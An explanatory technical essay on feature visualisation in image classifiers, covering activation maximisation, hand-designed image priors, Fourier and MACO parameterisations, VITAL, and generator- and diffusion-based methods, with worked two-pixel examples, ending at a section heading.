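# Feature visualisation by activation maximisation in image classifiers, and the effect of adding a class objective

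## What activation maximisation is

Activation maximisation is a way to find out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. Researchers keep the network fixed and search for the input that makes that part respond most strongly. For a network that works on images, the result is an image that a person can look at. If the search on one part of an animal classifier produces an image of striped fur, that is some evidence that the part detects striped fur. Using synthetic images in this way is called feature visualisation.

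Searching only for an image that maximises activation usually produces something close to coloured static. Practical versions of the method therefore also steer the image towards something people can recognise, and some do so using information about a class, such as "dog" or "bell pepper". This makes it unclear whether the image depicts the part of the network under study or mostly the class.

### From pixels to class probabilities

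An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers and outputs one score for each category it was trained on. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Most networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories.

An image classifier's layers turn pixels into category scores. In a convolutional network, each convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the output of the previous layer. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One filter's responses at all positions make up a channel, and the response at a single position belongs to a neuron. Training adjusts the weights until the scores favour the correct categories.

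A "unit" is any part of the network whose response is a single number: a neuron, a channel averaged over its positions, a direction in a layer (a weighted sum of its neurons), or a class output. A hidden unit is in an intermediate layer and has no class label, so researchers visualise it to learn what it responds to. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied the method to MobileNet, a small convolutional network. The early layers produced edges and fine textures, the middle layers honeycombs, grids and spirals, and the late layers fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. The paper also applied the method to a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them. For this network, it treated one hidden dimension, taken over all patches, as the counterpart of a channel.

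The final layer produces a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns all the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into class probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A logit depends on the evidence for its own class, but a probability depends on every logit, so a class's probability can rise just because the logits of other classes fall.

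### Climbing the gradient

Write $a(x)$ for the response of the chosen unit to an image $x$. Activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

the image at which that response is largest. Nobody can try every image, so researchers climb towards a maximum in small steps. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, set out the usual procedure:

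1. Start from an image of random pixels.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value went up slightly.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Repeat until the activation reaches a chosen level or the steps run out.

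Training a network uses the same machinery, except that training changes the weights and here the weights stay fixed. Only the image moves.

Suppose an image has two pixels and a unit's activation is $a = 2x_1 - x_2$, which increases as the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker. The gradient is $(2, -1)$ everywhere. One step of size 0.1 from $(0, 0)$ leads to $(0.2, -0.1)$, where the activation is $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$. Every later step adds another 0.5, so the activation grows without bound and $x^*$ does not exist.

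Subtracting a penalty of half the image's squared length, $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, changes the gradient of the objective to $(2 - x_1,\ -1 - x_2)$. This gradient shrinks as the image approaches $(2, -1)$ and is zero there. The new objective is at its maximum at that point, where the unit's activation is 5. The penalty doesn't depend on the unit, but it determines where the search stops, and for a more complex unit it would also affect what the image looks like.

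Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They prevented the runaway differently, by searching only among images of a fixed length. (In the two-pixel case, a length of $\sqrt{5}$ gives $(2, -1)$ again.) Their networks were small and had learned from unlabelled data, either handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) or patches of natural scenes (12 by 12). For each unit they ran the search from nine random starts, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, since the response of a unit in the third layer could easily have had many separate peaks. They also fed each finished pattern back into the network, and for the most part it excited only the unit they had built it for.

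On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on a single answer. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked so well earlier because the data were so simple. A 224-by-224 image has about 125 times as many pixels as one of these patches.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) credits Erhan and colleagues with the technique, notes that a later group extended it to whole classes to visualise what an unsupervised network had learned about them, and turns to visualising convolutional classifiers.

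### Looking through a dataset instead

A more obvious way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues began from this idea but saw no good reason to search only among images that somebody had already collected.

Nguyen and colleagues list several problems with retrieval. It requires a pass over a large dataset, which may not contain the most informative image. Someone also has to work out what the top images have in common. And a photograph usually contains several things the unit could be responding to, so if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch caused the response. The prompts in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) partly resolve this ambiguity by pairing each retrieved image with an overlay that is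 redder where the activation is higher. The overlay narrows down the region, but a region can still combine colour, texture and shape.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that synthesis is useful because it separates what causes a unit's response from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. If branches do not affect the unit's response, the gradient does not push the image towards containing them. The paper also acknowledges the advantages of retrieving real photographs. These show a unit's weak and middling responses as well as its strongest, and they are more varied than the images from an optimiser that keeps returning to the same extreme. Retrieved images are also easier to recognise.

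### Why the plain search gives static

Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels and changed them, without any constraint, to raise the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The network labelled the result a bell pepper, but to a human it looks like noise. The pattern is high-frequency, meaning that brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas in photographs they mostly vary smoothly.

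Part of the cause is how networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Many convolutions move their filter two pixels at a time, a stride of 2. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, applied at stride 2 to a uniform image. Each pixel meets only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 for three in every four pixels and −1 for the fourth. This forms a regular grid over the whole picture, regardless of its content. A one-by-one filter at stride 2, which the common ResNet-50 network contains, is worse. *Model Stitching and Visualization* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the positions entering such a layer receive any gradient through it. Gradient ascent adds these grids to the image at every step.

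Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect in full-sized networks. They tracked how much fine-grained variation the gradient contained at each layer of a ResNet-50 and found a jump at each max-pooling step, where the network keeps the largest value in a small block and drops the rest. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, and because it had learned nothing about images, the noise in its gradient must come from the architecture. When they replaced max-pooling with averaging, the curve was clearly different.

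This explains the texture of each step better than it explains why the finished static activates the unit so strongly. Changing all 150,528 pixel values in the directions the gradient favours can add up to a large change in activation, even if each change is too small to notice. Adversarial examples rely on the same effect. For example, an almost invisible change to a photograph of a school bus can make the network label it an ostrich. Also, nothing in $a(x)$ favours a natural picture over a noisy one. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) makes this point about CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Both recognisable and noise-like images can match the same target, and optimising the pixels directly tends to produce noise. Olah and colleagues said in 2017 that they did not fully understand why the patterns form, and the later measurements explain only the gradient's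 role.

### One neuron, several meanings

Even a perfectly clean image can mislead if the unit responds to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show a neuron in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, that responds to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars. A unit that responds to both human and lion faces can still be described as a face unit, but cats and cars have no such obvious link. A single run of the search may well show only one of them.

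The usual explanation is superposition. A network must represent more patterns than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping combinations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three patterns. It can give the first pattern the activations $(1, 0)$ and the second $(0, 1)$, but the third must use both neurons, say as $(0.7, 0.7)$. The first neuron then responds to both the first and third patterns, even if they are unrelated. This overlap does little harm to the network's performance if the patterns seldom occur together, but it makes the neuron harder for researchers to interpret.

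One remedy is to look at directions in a layer instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of components, only a few of which may be active at once. Each component has its own direction in the layer, and that direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a related network, called a transcoder, to expand the 768 values at each layer of a CLIP model into 49,152 features, about 95% of which stay at zero for any given image.

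The strength of a sparse autoencoder feature is a single number that depends on the image, so the feature counts as a unit and the same search works on it. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent to increase the strength of one feature. These features often have a clearer meaning than neurons, but training doesn't guarantee this, and a feature has no label to check an image against.

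### What an objective may contain

Most of the variants that researchers use fit one formula:

$$J(x) = a(x) - \lambda R(x) + \eta f_c(x)$$

The first term, $a(x)$, is the activation of the unit under study. $R(x)$ is the image prior, which favours some images over others regardless of the unit. The prior can be a penalty, as in the two-pixel example, but restricting how the image is represented or using a generative model can do the same job without adding a term. The class term, $f_c(x)$, rewards the image for scoring highly on a class or concept $c$. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set the weights of the prior and the class term, and setting $\eta = 0$ removes the class term. The class term causes difficulty for hidden units, but not when the unit under study is itself a class output, because the image is then supposed to show the class.

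Suppose we add a class score $f_c = x_1 + 2x_2$, with a weight of 1, to the two-pixel example, keeping the unit $a = 2x_1 - x_2$ and the penalty the same. The maximum moves from $(2, -1)$ to $(3, 1)$. The class score rises from 0 to 5, while the unit's activation stays at 5. The second pixel has changed from dark to bright, so anyone who assumes the new image shows only what activates the unit will wrongly conclude that it responds to both pixels being bright. The activation alone can't reveal this mistake because it is the same for both images.

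Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that adding a task score changes the object of study, and that the resulting image may mainly reflect the task rather than what the unit detects. The toy case favours their argument because its class score pushes the image at right angles to the direction that activates the unit. In a trained network, a hidden unit may contribute directly to the class or have almost nothing to do with it, and the class term could distort what the image shows about the unit by very different amounts in the two cases.

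## Hand-designed limits that make the images readable

The image prior, $\lambda R(x)$ in the objective above, turns static into a picture. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) justify using a prior on the grounds that people run these networks on photographs, so how a network reacts to other kinds of image matters less. Nobody can define the set of natural images exactly, so researchers used rules of thumb, each meant to fix a fault they had noticed. Every rule also adds something to the picture that has nothing to do with the unit.

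### Limits on single pixels

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used the simplest rule, a squared-norm penalty. To visualise a class output, the paper searches for

$$\arg\max_x \; S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2,$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $\lVert x \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of all squared pixel values. The gradient of the penalty is $2\lambda x$, so every step pulls each pixel towards zero, and pulls extreme pixels hardest. Zero doesn't mean black here. The network had learned from images with the average training image subtracted, so the search started from an all-zero image and the authors added the average back at the end. A pixel that makes no difference to the class score therefore ends up at its average value in the training set.

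The penalty stops pixel values from growing too large, but it does little to reduce noise because it treats each pixel separately. For example, the pixel rows 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, −1, −1 both have a squared length of 4, so they receive the same penalty even though the second is much smoother.

A squared penalty also penalises ordinary pixel values. Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced it with a sixth power. If $r$ is the length of a pixel's colour vector and $B$ is a typical length, the pixel contributes $(r/B)^6$ to the penalty, before averaging over the image. That is 1/64 at half the typical length and 64 at twice it, so the penalty is small inside the normal range and large outside it. They also prohibited colour vectors longer than $2B$. This limit was not enough by itself, because pixels then tended to cluster at $2B$.

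### Limits on neighbouring pixels

Total variation penalises differences between neighbours, which is where noise shows up. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, first used it to reconstruct a photograph from a network's activations, and their 2015 paper carried it over to activation maximisation. For a greyscale image, the 2014 formula is

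$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, and counting only differences along the row, the alternating row above costs 6 and the smoother row costs 2.

The exponent $\beta$ determines how the penalty treats edges. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row, the penalty with $\beta = 1$ is 1 whether the rise happens in a single jump or in four steps of 0.25, so it does not favour gradual changes over sharp ones. This produced isolated spikes in the reconstructions, at the positions the network samples when it shrinks the image. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the penalty for the four steps is only $4 \times 0.0625 = 0.25$. The spikes disappeared, but the edges looked washed out. The 2015 paper used $\beta = 2$ by default.

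Penalising total variation produces an image of smooth patches with soft borders. If a unit detects one-pixel stripes, the penalty suppresses them just as it suppresses noise. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) object that total variation and blurring both suppress genuine fine detail, including edges.

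Blurring gets a similar effect without a penalty term. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, blurred the image slightly at every step of the search. Nguyen and colleagues write the step as

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $r$ is the blur and $\epsilon$ is the step size. One practical advantage is that $r$ can be any operation at all, even one with no gradient.

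Repeated blurring suppresses narrow patterns more than wide ones. For example, a blur might replace each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Applied once, it removes a long alternating row (1, −1, 1, −1, …), halves a row with stripes two pixels wide, and leaves a uniform row unchanged. If the gradient adds the same amount $g$ to each of these patterns at every step, the finest stripes never get stronger than $g$, the wider ones level off at $2g$, and the uniform brightness grows without limit. Overall brightness therefore has to be limited by something other than the blur.

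In practice researchers combined several rules. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that a search with no limits quickly reached over 99.99% confidence on unrecognisable images. It produced more recognisable ones by shrinking all pixel values a little at each step, applying a small blur, and setting the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. Yosinski and colleagues likewise zeroed pixels that were faint or had little effect on the unit. The zeroing therefore causes part of the empty space around objects in such images.

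A bilateral filter is gentler than an ordinary blur. It averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, so it smooths flat areas and keeps edges. Another gentler option is to blur the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail can still build up if it appears consistently in the gradient over many steps, but the optimiser amplifies less of the noise that changes from step to step.

### Random shifts and rotations

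A different fault is fragility. An image may excite a unit strongly and then lose most of its effect when it moves by a pixel or two, which suggests that the pattern exploits the layout of the network's pixel grid. The remedy is to search for an image that does well on average over many small changes:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ a(\tau(x)) \right],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation, such as a shift. Nobody computes the average exactly. Each step simply draws a new $\tau$.

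The filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 from the previous section, which produced a grid in the image at stride 2, shows why random shifts help. If the image shifts at random by zero or one pixel in each direction, each of the four weights applies to every pixel equally often. The average gradient is then $(1 + 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5$ at every pixel, so the grid disappears. Mahendran and Vedaldi give much the same explanation, that random shifts counteract the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers. Shifting produced larger and crisper structures in their images for the "tree frog" output of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

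Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, then shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

The finished picture can only show patterns that survive this treatment. That is fine for most units in the later layers, which tend to tolerate small movements. But if a unit responds to a horizontal line and not to one tilted by 3 degrees, the picture will hide that precision, because the search looked for a pattern that works across the whole range from −5 to 5 degrees.

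None of these rules does much to improve the overall composition. Nguyen and colleagues point out that images for the "bell pepper" output often contain several scattered fragments of pepper but no whole one. Perhaps the network learned only local cues such as shiny green skin. Or perhaps the search produces fragments because adding another patch of green skin is an easy way to raise the activation, while coordinating distant pixels is hard. The images alone can't show which explanation is right. Some researchers biased the changes towards the centre of the image, or started from an average of real training photographs. Both methods gave somewhat more coherent results, but a single central pepper in such an image may be partly due to the method rather than to what the network learned.

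### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, meaning striped patterns of different widths and directions. The Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}$, finds them. It gives one complex number per wave, whose magnitude is the wave's strength and whose phase says where the stripes lie. Olah and colleagues let the search adjust these numbers instead of the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z).$$

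Here $z$ holds the numbers the search adjusts, $w$ is a fixed set of weights that boosts the wide waves, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into pixels. This changes only the direction of steepest ascent, not the objective. Optimisation researchers call this technique preconditioning.

The two-pixel unit $a = 2x_1 - x_2$ shows how much difference this can make. Write the pixels in terms of a shared brightness $u$ and a contrast $v$:

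$$x_1 = 3u + v, \qquad x_2 = 3u - v.$$

The factor 3 plays the role of $w$ by boosting the part that both pixels share. The activation becomes $3u + 3v$, with gradient $(3, 3)$. A step of size 0.1 from zero gives $u = v = 0.3$, which in pixels is $(1.2, 0.6)$. The ordinary pixel search went to $(0.2, -0.1)$. Both steps raise the activation, but the boosted step brightens the second pixel while the ordinary step darkens it. If the 3 is replaced with a 1, the step points along $(2, -1)$ again, so the change in direction comes from the boost, not the change of variables.

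Unconstrained searches also often produce garish colours, whereas in photographs the red, green and blue values at a point mostly rise and fall together. The search therefore adjusts three colour components that vary independently in photographs, and a fixed matrix converts them to red, green and blue.

The new coordinates may only speed up the search, or they may also change where it ends. With the squared penalty from the previous section, the two-pixel problem has a single peak at $(2, -1)$, and both searches would eventually reach it. A real network's response has many peaks, and the direction of the early steps can decide which one the search climbs. Olah and colleagues weren't sure which explanation applied. Their searches kept improving when run for exponentially longer, so the searches had not finished. This fits the idea that the new coordinates mostly add speed. But the new coordinates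 also reduced the noise with every other rule switched off. Olah and colleagues thought the resulting images looked a lot better, but noted that fair comparisons are hard because each method has its own settings to tune.

A search that stops after a few hundred steps tends to produce broad shapes and natural colour combinations, partly because of $w$ and the colour matrix.

### Several images for one unit

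All of these methods return one image per run, and runs from different random starts often end up looking alike. This is a problem if a unit responds to several kinds of thing. Olah and colleagues dealt with it by optimising a batch of images together and adding a diversity term that rewards them for being different. In general form, the objective is

$$J(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_k a(x_k) - \mu \sum_{k<l} s(x_k, x_l),$$

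where $s$ measures how similar two images are and $\mu$ sets how much that matters. A common choice for $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The numbers can be the pixels or features computed from them.

For one neuron, a single image suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes showing. The diverse batch included images with no eyes, but all of them shared the texture of fur. Real photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, and included one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur. A neuron in a higher layer responded to several kinds of ball.

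The term can also produce differences that are irrelevant to the unit. Consider a unit $a = x_1$, which ignores the second pixel, and two images of length 1. With $\mu = 0.5$, the best solution is two copies of $(1, 0)$, which is correct because only that image maximises the unit's activation. With $\mu = 1$, those two copies score $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, but the pair $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$ scores $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$, because their cosine similarity is −0.5. The search now returns one image with a bright second pixel and one with a dark second pixel, although that pixel has no effect on the unit. Olah and colleagues saw something similar in practice, when the pressure to be different made unrelated details such as eyes appear. Nguyen and colleagues ask how different two images should be, and by what measure, and there is no obvious answer.

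It is easier to notice when this has happened. In the toy case, each image's activation fell from 1 to 0.5, so it helps to check that every image in a diverse batch still activates the unit about as strongly as the single best image does.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Olah and colleagues developed their recipe on GoogLeNet. According to Fel and colleagues, it fails on large ResNets and vision transformers, however many transformations one adds. They used the recipe to make images for all 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer and averaged the strengths of the waves. The images had far more energy in the narrow waves than ImageNet photographs do. The older networks LeNet and VGG did not show this. They suggest that boosting the wide waves favours them only weakly, so fine noise still appears in the images if the network is deep enough. The measurement fits this explanation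 but doesn't show which features of the newer networks allow the noise.

Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), takes the choice away from the search. It fixes the strength of every wave at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ a\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right) \right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\right].$$

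$\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of photographs such as ImageNet, $r$ is the list of average magnitudes, and $\varphi$ is the list of phases. The final image is $\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*})$. If $r$ makes one wide wave four times as strong as one narrow wave, that ratio holds in every MACO image. The search can only shift the waves, and it forms an edge by lining up many of them at the same place.

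Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to tune a penalty weight $\lambda$. It also replaces the squared-norm penalty, because the magnitudes alone determine the sum of the squared pixel values. MACO needs only two transformations, random noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

Fel and colleagues chose to free the phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. (The evidence is less one-sided than they imply. One study in their own reference list concludes that people categorise scenes at a glance by magnitude.)

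Fel and colleagues measured how much these limits reduce activation by removing the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. With crops and noise, the images reached an average logit of about 5. This rose to 8.2 without the crops, and to 11.7 without the noise as well. The older Fourier method reached 3.2 with its transformations and 12.4 without them. The transformations therefore cut the achievable logit by more than half, but automatic scores rate the resulting images as more natural. Fixing the magnitudes seems to reduce the logit very little, since 11.7 is close to 12.4.

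The magnitudes give every image the average photograph's mix of wide and narrow waves, whether the unit responds to clear sky or to gravel. As a result, parts of the image that aren't needed to activate the unit still fill up with pattern. MACO partly hides this with a transparency map. It averages the size of the gradient at each pixel over the whole search and fades out the areas where that average is small. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that showing some of what a network has learned, including its mistakes, may require images that don't have a natural spectrum.

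The magnitudes come from photographs in general, so they carry no information about any one class. VITAL is different in this respect.

### VITAL: matching the activations of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, start from another fault. The same motif repeats all over the image, and this still happens with MACO on recent networks. Maximising an activation encourages this repetition. If the unit is a channel averaged over positions, ten copies of the pattern that activates it most score higher than one.

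VITAL records how strongly a set of real reference images activates the channels in several layers of the network, then searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution, rather than one that maximises the unit. This penalises repetition, because an image covered in dogs would have too many high values in a dog-related channel compared with a photograph of one dog, which has a few high values and many low ones.

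VITAL compares distributions with a sort-matching loss. Suppose a channel has three positions, and the generated image gives the activations $(3, 1, 2)$ while a reference image gives $(0, 5, 6)$.

1. Sort the reference values: 0, 5, 6.
2. Rank the generated activations. The 3 is the largest, the 2 is in the middle and the 1 is the smallest.
3. Give each activation the reference value of the same rank as its target. The targets are $(6, 0, 5)$.
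4. Take the mean squared error: $\frac{(3-6)^2 + (1-0)^2 + (2-5)^2}{3} = \frac{19}{3} \approx 6.3$.

The gradient then raises the first and third activations and lowers the second. With several reference images, VITAL averages their sorted values before setting the targets. If a second reference gives $(2, 3, 4)$, the averages are 1, 4 and 5. The targets become $(5, 1, 4)$, and the error drops to 8/3.

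The loss does not depend on where features appear in the image. A reference of $(6, 5, 0)$ would have produced the same targets as $(0, 5, 6)$, so the loss guides the amount of each feature but not the arrangement. This probably explains VITAL's characteristic failures. Görgün and colleagues report trouble with complex scenes, and they attribute the unrealistic structure of a Persian cat to the loss. VITAL also keeps some of the older rules, namely small total-variation and squared-norm penalties and a random shift at every step.

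The objective does not contain $a(x)$, so in the basic version the unit under study affects the generated image only through the choice of reference images. For a hidden unit, Görgün and colleagues cut the training photographs into patches and keep the 50 that activate it most, taking at most one from each photograph. They can also group a larger set of patches by similarity and make one image per group, which serves the same purpose as a diversity term but uses real data. For one channel of a ResNet-50, this produced separate images of a burrito and a dog's body, which MACO had merged into one.

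For a class output, VITAL's reference images are 50 randomly chosen photographs of that class. Its objective has no class term, but the photographs supply class information, and the picture depends heavily on it. When Görgün and colleagues picked reference images without regard to class or activation, the pictures lost coherence. When they mixed in 5, 10 and then 20 images from other classes, the pictures got steadily worse.

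Another problem with matching photographs is that those that activate an animal-ear unit usually also contain grass, so a good match will include grass even if the unit ignores it. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit and matches the products instead. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the unit and works backwards, dividing its activation among the inputs that produced it. In the simplest version, each input's share is its activation times its weight. If an ear channel has activation 4 and weight 0.5, and a grass channel has activation 10 and weight 0.01, their shares are 2 and 0.1. Multiplying by the activations again gives 8 for the ear and 1 for the grass, although the grass channel was more active.

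Görgün and colleagues compare images made with and without this weighting. For a unit that detects ears, the weighting removes background features. They also tried it on class outputs, where VITAL normally omits it. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted image shows little more than the cap and the colour associated with its spores, while the unweighted one shows a more complete mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off, in which the unweighted image is easier for people to understand but the weighted one is more faithful to how the network classifies.

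The comparison uses only a few pictures and no quantitative measure, and it assumes that the relevance scores are right. If a network relied on grass to recognise an animal and the scores missed it, the weighting would hide this. But if the scores are roughly correct, the standard "agaric" image includes a stem because photographs of agarics do, even though the network makes little use of it.

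## Image generators and diffusion models as a source of realism

An image generator is a neural network that produces realistic pictures. It learns to do this from a whole training set, whereas VITAL relies on a few dozen reference photographs for realism. Researchers connect the generator to the network under study and use the search to control which picture the generator produces. The results look much more like photographs than those made with hand-designed limits, but it is harder to tell which parts of the picture are there because of the unit.

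### Searching the input of a generator

A generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $h$, the code, into an image $G(h)$. In 2016, Nguyen and several co-authors proposed searching for the best code instead of the best pixels. They called the method deep generator network activation maximisation, or DGN-AM:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; a(G(h)) - \lambda R(h).$$

The gradient runs backwards through the network under study to the image, then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

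According to their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues built the generator by taking the part of CaffeNet that turns an image into 4,096 numbers and training a second network to turn those numbers back into the image. The training also rewarded the second network for producing images that a third network classified as real photographs.

The code is far shorter than an image for CaffeNet, which has more than 150,000 pixel values. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, which makes static hard to produce and large, coherent shapes easy. The penalty $R$ now applies to the code. Nguyen and his co-authors used a small squared-norm penalty and clipped extreme values, because the generator had been trained only on the codes of real images.

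The same generator also worked for networks trained on other data, including a scene classifier and a network that classifies activities in video. It can also visualise hidden units. In the scene network, highlighted regions of real photographs suggested that one unit detected television screens. The DGN-AM images suggested that it also responded to people on the screens.

### Sampling instead of climbing to a peak

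DGN-AM images for one unit tend to look alike, and they resemble the nine validation photographs that activate the unit most. To address this, Nguyen and other co-authors introduced Plug and Play Generative Networks in 2017, which draw random samples instead of searching for one best image.

The survey explains this in terms of probability. One model, $p(x)$, describes how likely an image $x$ is to occur among realistic images. The network under study supplies another, $p(y = c \mid x)$, which is the share that the chosen unit $c$ receives after a softmax over its layer. For a class output, this share is the class probability. The sampler moves towards images for which the product of the two is high:

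$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y = c \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards meeting the condition that unit $c$ responds more than the rest of its layer. The $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards realism. The last term is random noise, which keeps the sampler moving from one image to another. Plug and Play networks apply this rule to the code $h$ instead of the pixels. For the realism step, they use a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from codes. If a code is slightly unrealistic, the difference between the autoencoder's output and its input points towards more typical codes.

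Nguyen and colleagues treat older methods as special cases of the same rule, with different step sizes:

| Method | $\epsilon_1$ | $\epsilon_2$ | $\epsilon_3$ | Source of realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained search | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Squared-norm penalty | 1 | $\lambda$ | 0 | A bell curve around the average training image |
| DGN-AM | 1 | 1 | 0 | The generator, with simple limits on the code |
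| Plug and Play | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 | The generator, with a learned model of its codes |

The softmax makes the condition selective: a class's softmax share rises only if its unit gains on the others. Maximising the raw "hartebeest" score instead tends to produce an image that also excites the "impala" output, because the two antelopes look alike. The logarithm also matters, since the gradient of a share $s$ equals $s$ times the gradient of $\log s$. When the share is 0.001, maximising it directly gives a gradient a thousand times smaller than maximising its logarithm. Earlier researchers had got poor images by maximising class probabilities, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this kind of numerical problem was the reason.

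The two-pixel unit $a = 2x_1 - x_2$ shows the effect of the noise. Its penalty of half the squared length corresponds to a prior in which each pixel follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Suppose the condition step uses the activation itself, both step sizes are 0.1 and the noise has variance 0.2. Without the noise, every run ends at $(2, -1)$. With the noise, the sampler drifts to the same area but keeps moving around it, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each pixel. One sample might be $(1.2, -1.9)$, with an activation of 4.3, and another $(3.1, -0.4)$, with an activation of 6.6.

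With two pixels, the peak of the distribution represents the samples reasonably well, but Zhou and colleagues argue that this fails in high dimensions. If $d$ pixels follow independent bell curves with standard deviation 1, a typical sample lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the peak, and almost no samples lie near it. For an image of 150,528 values, that distance is 388. The best image can therefore be very unlike the images it is meant to represent. Real images don't follow independent bell curves, so the number is only an illustration.

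The variety of Plug and Play images depends partly on the sampler's settings. The textbook form of this sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, rejects some steps so that each image appears in proportion to its probability. Plug and Play networks omit the rejections, and researchers choose the three step sizes separately. In the two-pixel example, cutting the noise variance to a quarter halves the spread of the samples without any change to the unit.

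### Diffusion models

Later methods replace this generator with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. During training, the model sees real images $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_i}\, \varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $i$ rises, and it learns to estimate the noise. Subtracting that estimate gives a guess at the clean image. For example, if $\bar\alpha_i = 0.64$, a pixel with a clean value of 1 and noise of 0.5 becomes $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. If the model estimates the noise correctly, it recovers $(1.1 - 0.3)/0.8 = 1$. When there is a lot of noise, many clean images are possible and the guess is a blurry average of them. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise, guesses the clean image, moves part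 of the way towards the guess, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. Some diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, also take a text prompt that steers every step.

### Searching for a prompt

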